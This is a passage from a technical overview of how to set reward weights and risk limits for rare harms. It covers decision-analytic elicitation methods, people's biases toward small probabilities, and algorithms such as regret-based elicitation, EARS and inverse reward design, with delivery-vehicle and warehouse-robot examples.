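Once a policy meets the limit, making it safer adds no reward. With a 3% limit, the warehouse robot would choose 8 points and a 3% chance of harm over 7.9 points and no harm. Similarly, the model in Safe RLHF's third round was already safe enough, so training mostly kept harm where it was and improved helpfulness.

A designer can set a limit on harm and still penalize all harm. With a penalty of 50 per harm, the 8-point policy would score 6.5 and the harmless policy 7.9, so the robot would choose the harmless one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) similarly trains language models with multipliers for the firm requirements and hand-set weights for everything else. This approach requires the designer to choose both the weights and the limits.

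## Questions that reveal the trade-offs people endorse

Instead of finding weights and limits by trial and error, designers can ask people what trade-offs they accept. In a process called elicitation, decision analysts ask structured questions and calculate weights from the answers. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) sets out the standard approach.

Most of the questions ask people to compare options, because people often struggle to describe their own trade-offs. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of money lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 74% of participants' choices in 13 new pairs when it saw their earlier choices, and 71% when it saw their instructions. It needed only two past choices to predict as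 well as it did from the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so most of the gap seems to come from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. The gap was small on average but largest among people who made choices like those in the Allais example. Participants were only slightly better than chance at picking which version of the agent predicted their choices better.

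### From objectives to questions

A company writing the reward function for a delivery vehicle should list what matters before anyone looks at the available driving policies. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* criticises ordinary decision analysis for starting from a fixed set of options, which leaves people reacting to the options they are given.

The list might include injuries, property damage, late parcels and hard braking. The analyst asks why each one matters. An injury matters in itself, but hard braking matters only because it can hurt someone or break a parcel. The definition of the task should include only things that matter in themselves, so that the same harm isn't counted twice. People also leave things off their lists. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that firms often judge their strategic options by too few criteria.

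Each end goal then needs a measurable attribute and a range. For safety, the attribute could be the number of injuries per year that need medical treatment, and the range could run from zero to the number the most dangerous policy would cause.

The analyst asks about trade-offs only after that. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. A weighted sum also assumes that this exchange rate doesn't depend on the level of a third objective. In the interviews for *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), analysts checked whether people accepted such conditions before using a simple sum.

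### Four ways to ask

*Setting population-size targets for geese causing socio-economic conflicts* describes how swing weighting works. The respondent imagines an option with the worst result on every objective, then picks the one objective they would most like to move from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The respondent then ranks the other swings and scores them relative to the first.

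For a fleet that makes 10 million deliveries a year, the question might be: "Every delivery is half an hour late, and each year the fleet damages property 2,500 times and injures two people. Which of these would you fix first?" One respondent might answer as follows:

| Objective | Worst result per year | Best result | Points for the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10 million half-hour delays | None | 100 |
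| Property damage | 2,500 events | None | 50 |
| Injury | 2 people | None | 20 |

Injury gets the fewest points because its swing covers only two injuries, while the delay swing covers 10 million delays. The analyst divides each swing's points by its number of events to get a weight per event. An injury is worth 10 points and a delay 0.00001, so one injury counts as much as a million delays.

In a *standard gamble*, the respondent compares a certain outcome with a lottery and gives the probability that would make the two equally good, called the probability equivalent. For example, a respondent's accepted risk is their answer to this question: "One route is certain to make the delivery 30 minutes late. Another will be on time but might injure someone. What is the highest chance of injury at which you would take the second route?"

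A *certainty equivalent* question fixes the probabilities and asks for an outcome: "A route has an equal chance of being on time or 60 minutes late. What certain delay would be just as bad?"

*Even swaps* remove one objective from the comparison at a time. Aalto University's *Smart Choices* describes the method as making two options equal on one attribute and compensating for the change on another. Suppose a short route runs 20 minutes late and damages property 3 times per 10,000 deliveries, while a long route runs 35 minutes late and damages property once. The analyst asks: "If the short route damaged property only once per 10,000 deliveries, how much extra delay would cancel out that improvement?" If the respondent says 12 minutes, they consider the short route as good as one that runs 32 minutes late and damages property once. The respondent should therefore prefer the short route to the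 long one, which does the same damage but runs 35 minutes late, and the analyst can conclude this without asking for a weight.

### Weights for the delivery vehicle

Suppose a respondent would accept a chance of injury of up to 1 in 1,000,000 to avoid a certain 30-minute delay. To avoid the same delay, they would accept a chance of property damage of up to 1 in 2,000. If the delay loses 1 point, each expected penalty must also equal 1 point at the indifference point:

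$$\frac{w_{injury}}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1 \qquad \frac{w_{damage}}{2{,}000} = 1$$

The weights are therefore 1,000,000 for an injury and 2,000 for property damage, so one injury counts as much as 500 cases of property damage. The respondent never stated that ratio, so the analyst asks about it directly: "How many cases of property damage would be as bad as one injury?"

An answer of 500 would fit. If the respondent says 50, at least one of the three answers has to change. Changing only one of them would mean one of these revisions:

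| Answer to revise | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted chance of injury | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accepted chance of damage | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Damage events per injury | 50 | 500 |

The choice of revision matters because the first makes the vehicle ten times as willing to risk an injury, and the second makes it a tenth as willing to risk damage. The respondent can't tell from the arithmetic which answer is wrong, so they have to look at all three answers again. They may find that they pictured a scratched bumper in one question and a wrecked shopfront in another.

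Official prices provide another check. At the federal value of travel time, a half-hour delay for one person is worth $10.90. The weights then imply $21,800 per damage event and $10.9 million per injury. The injury figure is much closer to the official $13.7 million for a death than to the $1.44 million for a serious injury. Someone who was thinking of a broken wrist should probably lower the injury weight. The question should also have included the severity of the injury.

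The analyst can also describe the consequences for the whole fleet. If the fleet took the maximum accepted risk on each of its 10 million deliveries in a year, it would save 5 million hours and injure about ten people. A respondent who is comfortable with a "one in a million" risk may be uncomfortable with those totals.

### Value functions and utility functions

A *value function* describes how strongly someone prefers one certain outcome to another. A *utility function* describes how they choose among lotteries. The two can differ, and a reward function should be based on the utility function because training averages over uncertain outcomes.

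To measure value, an analyst might ask which delay is half as bad as a 60-minute delay. Suppose the respondent says 40 minutes, because the last 20 minutes cause as much trouble as the first 40. The analyst then asks which certain delay is as bad as an equal chance of no delay or a 60-minute delay. If the answer is again 40, the growing trouble of long delays explains all of the respondent's caution. If the answer is 45, the respondent would accept five more minutes of delay to avoid the gamble.

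A designer who asked only the first question would miss those five minutes. Swing weighting and the even-swaps method have the same limitation because their questions don't involve probabilities. Such questions can show how people trade one guaranteed outcome against another, but not their attitude to risk.

Even the two gambles about the delivery vehicle only partly test a respondent's attitude to risk, because each involves a single harm. To find out how the respondent views large accidents, the analyst could offer a choice between a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of injuring one person and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of injuring ten people at once. The weighted sum gives both options the same score, so it leaves out the risk attitude of a respondent who strongly prefers the first.

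### Weights that ignore the range

Swing weights have to grow with the range. If the worst policy injured 20 people a year instead of two, removing all the injuries would be worth ten times as much, so the injury swing should rise from 20 points to 200 for every 100 points on delay. If the respondent still says 20, the weight per injury falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the accepted chance of injury rises to 1 in 100,000, even though the respondent's views haven't changed.

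People don't fully adjust the weight they give an attribute to its range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three weighting methods in two experiments. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists the results on a scale from 0 (no adjustment for the range) to 1 (full adjustment). Rating importance directly scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. But trade-off questions had another bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did.

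Monat's example of a car buyer shows how a partial adjustment can still lead to a bad decision. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On each attribute the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, so the $200 between the cheapest and most expensive cars is worth the full ten points. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets a total of 7. The Accord, which is best on everything except price, gets 3 (Monat prints 0.3, but the weights and scores give 3). If the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the narrow price range, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. If the buyer adjusts them only as much as Fischer found with swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

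Monat concedes that inadequate adjustment often doesn't affect the final choice. The proposed remedy is to set the ends of each scale at what the buyer considers very good or very bad in general, regardless of the options available. Asking about one injury and one delay also avoids the problem, because the question doesn't depend on a range.

### Certainty and gambles

Standard gambles have a different weakness. They always include a certain option, and people give extra weight to certainty, as the Allais choices showed. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility theory described choices accurately away from certainty but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants.

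Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) tested whether five kinds of question about health gave the same answers in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*. They questioned 65 economics students in sessions at least a week apart. One question described living for 24 years with moderate pain and anxiety and some difficulty walking and washing. The students said what chance of 24 years in full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good. The median answer was 68%, which means accepting a 32% risk of death for a cure.

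In a later session, each student saw the same gamble with their own probability filled in and said how many years in poor health would be equally good. A consistent student would say 24, but the median answer was 27. When the original question was about 13 years, the median answer was 17.

The answers shifted further when neither option was certain. The students gave the chance of 24 years in full health that they considered as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in poor health, with death as the alternative in both. The median answer was 17%. Under expected utility theory, this makes poor health worth 49% of full health (0.17/0.35) and raises the accepted risk of death from 32% to 51%.

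*Lottery Equivalents* therefore recommends comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. For the delivery vehicle, the analyst could ask what chance of injury the respondent would accept to avoid a 50% chance of the half-hour delay. If certainty played no part in the original answer, the new answer should be 1 in 2,000,000. This seems to help but isn't a complete fix. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, the two methods that compared lotteries with lotteries agreed only if we assume that every extra year of life is worth the same.

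Analysts can also correct the answers afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, did this with formulas from prospect theory, which describes people as giving small probabilities too much weight and feeling losses more strongly than equal gains. The correction removed the gap between standard gambles and certainty equivalents in their experiment, but similar corrections worked less well on the 65 students. Without correction, 6 to 9 of the ten comparisons between methods showed a significant difference, depending on the question. With the usual settings for prospect theory, 4 to 7 still did. Fitting the settings to the students' own answers cut this to between 1 and 4, but doing so requires many answers from each group.

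The mismatch in the delivery example might also arise because people distort probabilities. By the usual formula for losses, people treat a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 like one of about 1 in 14,000, and a chance of 1 in 2,000 like one of about 1 in 190. The respondent whose gambles implied 500 damage events per injury would then consider an injury about 72 times as bad as a damage event, which is fairly close to the 50 they gave when asked directly. The formula comes from experiments with much larger probabilities, so it isn't a sound basis for correcting the weights. Still, the calculation suggests that the direct answer may be more trustworthy than the gambles.

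### Very small probabilities

The risks of serious harm that people accept are usually tiny, and many people can't tell tiny risks apart. *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), a collection of US Environmental Protection Agency workshop papers, describes a survey in which 32% of respondents didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. In another survey, people offered to pay about as much to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from a bus trip as to remove a 7 in 100,000 risk.

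A common problem in research on the value of a statistical life is that people's stated willingness to pay doesn't depend detectably on the size of the risk reduction. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review of 405 survey-based studies, fewer than 20% of which detected such a dependence.

Pictures can help. One of the workshop papers reports preliminary results from telephone interviews in which 1,104 Americans, who had received a packet in the post, said what they would pay for a side-impact airbag. Some were told it would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others that it would cut the risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000. The second reduction is twice as large, so in theory that group should have offered about twice as much.

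| Visual aid | Payment for twice the reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 times as much |
| Linear scale of risks | 1.37 times |
| Logarithmic scale of risks | 1.65 times |
| Sheet of 25,000 dots | 1.92 times |

Without a visual aid, payments for the larger reduction in mortality risk implied a value of life 45% lower than payments for the smaller one did. The published study, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001), concluded that only the logarithmic scale and the dots gave payments consistent with the theory. The dots may not work as well for every kind of risk.

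Analysts could also ask about larger risks. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite evidence that people understand cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of around 1 in 1,000, and remember them better three weeks later. They propose asking about risks of around 1 in 100 and correcting for the ways large risks differ from small ones, such as the strain on a person's budget. They have so far tested this correction only on simulated answers. For the delivery vehicle, the analyst could ask what delay would be as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of injury. The weights imply 100 half-hour delays, or 50 hours. But a single 50-hour delay may be much worse than 100 short ones, so a person who gives a different answer hasn't necessarily misjudged the probability.

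### Wording and missing opinions

Describing the same facts differently can also change people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that people choose differently when they read about 90% survival than when they read about 10% mortality. It also describes surveys in which people answered the same political questions months apart and gave almost unrelated answers, which suggests that many of them had no opinion to report.

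Inconsistent answers can affect what an AI system learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing training data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So a designer who never checks for consistency is letting unstable answers decide a substantial share of cases. This doesn't prove the new verdicts are better, because people may be inconsistent about hard cases for good reasons.

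An analyst can easily check whether wording affects the risk a respondent accepts by asking about "one injury per million deliveries" and, a few weeks later, about "999,999 deliveries in a million without an injury". If the accepted risk changes, the respondent needs to see both versions.

### Using several methods together

Analysts often use more than one method because each has its own bias, but the second method isn't fully independent of the first. *Does technique matter*, a pilot study of three techniques for weighting criteria, found that respondents who had already used another technique gave more similar weights to important and unimportant criteria. Their first set of answers seems to have served as an anchor. Varying the order of the methods across respondents shows how large this effect is, and leaving time between sessions may reduce it.

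Some disagreement will usually remain. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) describes a version of swing weighting in which respondents can give a range, and the analyst keeps every set of weights that fits. Suppose the delivery respondent settles on a range of 50 to 500 damage events per injury. If the same driving policy is best throughout that range, the company doesn't need a more precise answer. Otherwise, further questions should focus on the rates at which the best policy changes, and algorithms can choose those questions.

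These remedies make elicitation more accurate, but the best weight anyone can get for a rare harm may still be wrong by a factor of two or three. That would be far more accurate than Isele and colleagues' collision penalty.

### Do the questions uncover preferences or create them?

Keeney and Raiffa present their questions as a way for decision makers to examine their true feelings, which assumes those feelings already exist. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues instead that people construct preferences partly through the interaction itself.

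How to handle inconsistent answers, such as 500 and 50, depends on whether the analyst thinks the respondent already had a rate in mind. If so, both answers are imperfect measurements of that rate, and it makes sense to combine them into something like 160. If not, the average measures nothing, and the respondent still has to choose a rate.

For rare harms, the evidence mostly suggests that people construct their preferences when asked. A sheet of dots can change their answers so much that they probably don't have a fixed price for a 1-in-10,000 risk. But they don't invent their answers entirely on the spot. Past choices predicted 74% of new ones in Ellis and Huang's experiment, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even constructed preferences reveal something about what a person cares about. Someone may be sure that an injury is much worse than a dented gate but not know whether it is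 50 or 500 times worse.

The questions are still useful despite that uncertainty, because the reward function will contain a rate whether or not anyone asks. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* suggests that analysts build a model of the decision with an accountable decision maker and include everyone's concerns. Suppose a respondent compares 500 with 50, considers ten injuries a year and settles on 200. They have made a commitment that they can explain and later revise, and it doesn't matter much whether they had that number in mind before the interview. They may have chosen it only to satisfy an analyst who wanted consistent numbers, so it is worth asking again a few weeks later.

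If questions help to create preferences, whoever writes them has some control over the result. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system can satisfy people's stated preferences by influencing what they come to want. If a company that wanted faster deliveries described the delay as a missed hospital appointment and the injury as an "incident", people would probably accept a higher risk. Publishing the questions along with the weights would let others reword them and see whether the answers change.

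## Algorithms that turn answers into weights

An analyst can find two or three weights by hand, but a reward function with ten would take more questions than most people are willing to answer. Several algorithms reduce the number of questions by using earlier answers to choose the next one.

### How an answer narrows the weights

Suppose the delivery company needs only two weights, one for injuries and one for property damage. An algorithm describes two imaginary years, A and B, and asks which is better. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ list how often each kind of event happens in the two years, and w lists the weights, choosing A means that

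$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) > 0$$

The differences between the years, each multiplied by its weight, must add up to a total that favours A. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the answer rules out every point on one side of a straight line through the origin. Later answers narrow the wedge that remains.

| Year A | Year B | Better year | Damage events as bad as one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 injury, no damage | No injuries, 100 damage events | B | More than 100 |
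| 3 injuries, 100 damage events | 1 injury, 900 damage events | A | 100 to 400 |
| 2 injuries, 300 damage events | 1 injury, 500 damage events | B | 200 to 400 |

Only the differences between the two options matter. In the middle row, the respondent accepts two more injuries to avoid 800 damage events, so they must consider an injury less than 400 times as bad as a damage event. With three weights, the line becomes a plane and the wedge becomes a cone, but each answer still rules out every set of weights on one side of the plane.

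A choice between two options can at best halve the set of possible weights. Ten well-chosen questions can therefore shrink the set to about a thousandth of its original size, while badly chosen ones may rule out almost nothing.

### Stopping before the weights are known

The exact weights are often unnecessary. The warehouse robot from the earlier example should use its careful policy at any penalty between 100 and 600 points per harm, so a company can stop asking questions once it knows the penalty is in that range.

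Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built a method around this idea. A policy's *regret* under some reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward function. Their method picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, given the answers so far. Suppose the company knows only that the robot's penalty is between 50 and 700:

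| Policy | Score at a penalty of 50 | Score at a penalty of 700 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Careful | 5.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Fast | 7.5 | −25 | 25 |

Of these three policies, the careful one has the smallest maximum regret. A more familiar cautious rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case score, would leave the robot idle.

The method then asks whether a reward is above or below the middle of its remaining range. An analyst can put this question to people as a standard gamble. If the true penalty is 300, the respondent says that it is below 375 and then that it is above 212.5. The Careful policy is best for every penalty still in the range, so its regret is zero and the questions stop.

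In 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 50 unknown rewards, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of the uncertainty about the rewards. The questions left out most of the rewards because those couldn't affect the choice of policy. The answers came from a simulated respondent that made no mistakes, and computing the exact regret was practical only for small tasks.

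The drawback is that the answers fit one environment. A range of 212.5 to 375 is enough to decide what the robot should do in this warehouse, but it may not be enough in another.

### Questions that people can answer

Later work in robotics used comparisons between whole trajectories. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built each pair of trajectories so that the answer would rule out as much as possible of the remaining space of weights. In simulated driving, their method found the intended reward function faster than methods that didn't choose or construct questions this way. They also ran a study with real people.

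*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, notes that later researchers found the goal of removing the most space ill-posed. Under the usual model of noisy answers, for example, showing the same trajectory twice appears to be a perfect question. Each answer has a 50% chance whatever the weights are, so either one seems to remove half the possibilities, even though it gives no information about the weights.

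A question may be informative in theory but too hard for a person to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that must learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting the range in half means asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better, and nobody can tell. The paper's algorithm instead chooses questions whose answers are hard to predict but easy for the person to give. It also stops when another answer is worth less than the effort of giving it. In tests with a robot arm, users preferred this approach.

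Bıyık and colleagues first have the person demonstrate the task by operating the robot, then ask questions to refine what the robot has learned. Starting with demonstrations reduces the number of questions needed, but demonstrations may be a poor guide to how much risk people want the robot to take. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they do.

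### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox propose a process that starts earlier, with a plain description of the task. The designer works out the objectives as Keeney recommends, then finds a measure for each one, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable.

An algorithm then picks the lowest-cost set of outcome variables that covers the rest. It uses a graph of which variables cause which, and treats a variable as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its causes are covered. This should prevent double counting.

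The rule can also remove a harm from the reward function. In one example, trip time and collisions affect each other, and Shi and Knox break the loop by keeping only the effect of trip time on collisions. If the graph shows no other cause of collisions, the algorithm treats trip time as accounting for them and leaves them out. A designer would have to check the result manually.

To find the weights, the method invents two trajectories whose difference cuts through the centre of the remaining region. The number of questions grows in proportion to

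$$n \log \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With three weights, a starting size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, n log₂ κ is about 35. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the real number could be several times higher.

A tolerance of 0.001 is far too loose for rare harms. In the delivery example, an injury counted a million times as much as a delay, so if the injury weight is 1, the delay weight is 0.000001. An error of 0.001 in the delay weight could therefore raise the accepted chance of injury from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand. Setting that chance to within about 50% takes a tolerance of 0.0000005, which raises the number of questions from 35 to 68. That number is still manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

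The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that every answer is correct. Its questions can never produce a contradiction, because the algorithm generates only questions that earlier answers left open. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but analysts find mistakes through contradictions. The analyst found the delivery respondent's inconsistency only by asking directly for a ratio that earlier answers had already implied, a question that Shi and Knox's algorithm would not have generated.

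When two options are nearly tied, a wrong answer does little damage because it leaves the true weights just outside the remaining region, but a careless answer to an easy question can rule them out for good. If people answer correctly 95% of the time, they have a 17% chance of answering 35 questions without a mistake. Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or simulated answers, so nobody yet knows how much these mistakes matter.

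### Learning from imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a related method, EARS, on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway.

EARS begins with a conversation between two copies of a language model, one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They agree on a short list of things to measure, write code for each and guess its likely range. EARS then generates trajectories by picking numbers within those ranges, such as a severe lockdown with few critical cases. It selects for comparison the pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The trajectories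 don't have to be run in the real environment, so EARS can measure how much people mind car crashes without causing any.

Each task had two "true" reward functions for EARS to recover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each learned reward function by ranking 500 trajectories under it and under the true one. The score is the rank correlation, so 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. For comparison, they asked a language model to write a reward function directly. In the results below, both methods worked from a description like one a careful person might write, and a language model answered EARS's questions.

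| Task | Model writes the reward function | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, objective 1 | −0.37 | −0.43 |
| Pandemic, objective 2 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, objective 1 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, objective 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, objective 1 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Traffic, objective 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The clearest success is the first insulin objective. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.85 means ordering 92.5% of trajectory pairs correctly, while 0.27 means 63.5%. But both scores are averages of only three runs, and the lower one varied a lot between runs.

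Both methods failed on the first pandemic objective, probably because of the odd way it weights one penalty against another. The two pandemic objectives are identical except that the first also penalises tightening the rules when infections are low. Tightening them by one stage when nobody is infected loses 10 points, as much as having the entire population critically ill for one time step. A reader couldn't reasonably infer that weighting from the description, which called keeping critical cases low the primary goal and said only that the agent should be "very hesitant" to tighten the rules when infections are low.

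A more detailed description, which stated the rate, raised EARS's score to 0.32. When the answers came from the true reward function instead, the score rose to 0.73. So the method could learn the objective fairly well from the right answers, but a description in words didn't produce them. A more detailed description hardly helped with the first traffic objective, where EARS reached only 0.20.

The true reward function answered all the questions in place of people. EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, and at ten seconds each, 2,000 would take a person about five and a half hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible.

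A reward function can get a high ranking score and still set the wrong risk tolerance, because two reward functions can rank outcomes identically and accept very different risks, as in the lorry example. Ranking 500 varied trajectories is a much harder test, but if few of them involve serious harm, a reward function can score well with the wrong weight on the worst outcome.

### When risk attitude looks like a strong preference

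Algorithms that learn from these trajectory comparisons usually assume that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. Suppose a car overtakes the lorry on a blind bend, meets nothing and saves two minutes. Its total reward is higher than if it had waited, but many people would call it the worse drive because the decision was reckless. An algorithm that uses only totals would infer from their answers that they don't mind delay.

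Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to answer the way an algorithm assumes they will. Showing them the relevant calculations worked, and so did training them. But when trained participants moved to a new task, they no longer followed any one rule, perhaps because doing so was too tiring. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

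Asking about lotteries instead of single drives avoids this confusion, but people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose someone thinks a collision is as bad as losing 100 points, but treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of one as if it were 1 in 50. They would give up 2 points to avoid that chance. An algorithm that assumes they weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities would calculate a collision weight of 2/0.001 = 2,000. The agent would then give up 2,000 points to avoid a collision that was sure to happen, twenty times what the person would.

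It takes questions about several probabilities to distinguish a dread of small chances from a strong dislike of collisions. Someone who dreads small chances but treats a 50% chance as roughly 50% will give up about 50 points to avoid a 50% chance of a collision if their true collision weight is 100. Someone with a true weight of 2,000 would give up 1,000.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to learn reward weights and risk attitude together. Simulated users compared possible actions for a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Some users averaged the outcomes, while others distorted probabilities and losses as prospect theory describes. One learning algorithm assumed that users averaged outcomes, and another estimated the distortions along with the weights.

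Each algorithm did best with the users it was designed for. With users who distorted probabilities, the ordinary algorithm kept making worse choices than the more flexible one, even as it received more answers. With users who averaged, the more flexible algorithm learned more slowly. Tung and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results don't yet cover very rare harms, because each action had 50 simulated outcomes and so the smallest chance of collision a question could include was 1 in 50.

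Their measure of success counts an action as good if it fits how the user chooses, including any distortions. Whether an agent should copy those distortions is a separate decision. If people would drop their extra caution after seeing the probability as a picture, the designer should keep the weight of 100 and discard the distortion. If they would still want the extra caution, the agent should probably be cautious too. Learning the weight and the distortion separately lets the designer make that choice.

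### Identifying a risk measure

A company that already measures its harms in a common unit, such as money, may only need to know how people feel about the spread of outcomes. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with 19 risk measures, including CVaR at several levels and others based on a single percentile or on the gap between good and bad outcomes. A person sees two investment portfolios, each described by its losses at different percentiles, and says which they would choose. The algorithm usually picks the pair of portfolios that best separates the two most likely measures.

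The method tolerates mistaken answers because no single answer rules out a measure. With the settings in the experiments, an answer that fits one measure and not another multiplies the odds between them by about 1.2. If every question separates the two measures and only 60% of answers reflect the person's real attitude, 100 questions give 20 more right answers than wrong ones, and so odds of about 55 to 1 for the right measure. If 90% do, 25 questions give the same odds. In simulations, the algorithm identified the right measure after about 100 questions even when only 60% of answers fit it.

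The calculation works because the simulated mistakes were random. If people overweight small probabilities in every answer, more questions will only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong measure.

The algorithm can also assign a high probability to a measure that is only close to the person's own. When the simulated person cared about the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which wasn't on the list of possible measures, the algorithm gave the average of the worst 10% a probability near 1. That measure gives a disaster rarer than 1 in 20 half the weight the person wanted. A designer who uses such a list should include the strictest measures that anyone might hold. Liu and colleagues also trained a trading agent on real stock prices to follow different measures, but all the answers about risk were simulated.

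### Treating stated weights as evidence

Sometimes a designer has already written the weights. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat those weights as evidence of what the designer wanted, and only for the environment the designer had in mind.

Suppose the warehouse robot's designer wrote a penalty of 150 per harm, saw the robot choose the careful policy and was satisfied. Any penalty between 100 and 600 would have produced the same behaviour, so the designer might have meant any of them. In symbols, if the true weights are $w^*$, the chance that a designer writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ is taken to be proportional to

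$$\exp\left(\beta\, E[w^* \cdot \phi]\right)$$

where φ is what happens when a robot follows the written weights in the original environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Working backwards gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the robot moves to a warehouse with a shortcut that earns 2 extra points and adds a 0.8% chance of harm. At a penalty of 150, the shortcut gains 0.8 points on average, so the robot should take it. At 600, it loses 2.8 points on average. A robot that takes the 150 literally uses the shortcut, but one that plans for the worst plausible weights avoids it.

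The robot's caution comes from an extra choice of how to handle doubt about the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and pick the route that does best under the worst of them. Planning for the average of the plausible weights would not make the robot cautious, because it is the same as using one fixed set of weights.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on a grid of dirt and grass. The designer's weights gave no useful guidance about lava, which appeared only after the robot was deployed. Robots that followed the weights literally often drove into the lava, while cautious robots mostly avoided it. The cautious method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It worked less well when the weights applied to the output of a classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

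The method needs a baseline to score behaviour against, as the calculation of accepted risk did. If the baseline is staying in place, the robot stays put whenever the weights are very uncertain. Typical behaviour in the original environment was the best baseline in these tests.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot would avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as readily as lava. They expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds such questions. The original experiments involved no human designers, so they don't show whether real people's mistakes fit the formula.

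### Choosing from a menu of policies

Another approach, called multi-objective reinforcement learning, is to train a range of policies first and let people choose among them. For the warehouse robot, a manager would see the reward and the chance of harm for the idle, careful and fast policies, and could choose one without thinking about a penalty. The choice also narrows the range of possible weights, since picking the careful policy implies a penalty between 100 and 600.

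How the designer builds the menu affects what people can choose. If the designer trained one policy for each of many penalties, the menu would leave out the steady policy from the earlier example, because that policy isn't the best one under any penalty. The menu would include it if the designer listed every policy that no other policy beats on both reward and harm.

Menus get harder to use as objectives are added, because there are more policies to show and more outcomes to compare. Regan and Boutilier warn that whole policies are hard to compare, and suggest summarising each policy's behaviour by how often the important events happen. For a rare harm, those frequencies are only as accurate as the simulator that produced them.

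The choice also doesn't carry over to new situations. If the company moves the robot to the warehouse with the shortcut, the shortcut is worth taking only if the penalty is below 250. The manager's choice of "careful" isn't enough to determine whether it is, so someone has to look at a new menu or answer another question.

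## Whether a trained agent adopts the risk attitude it was given

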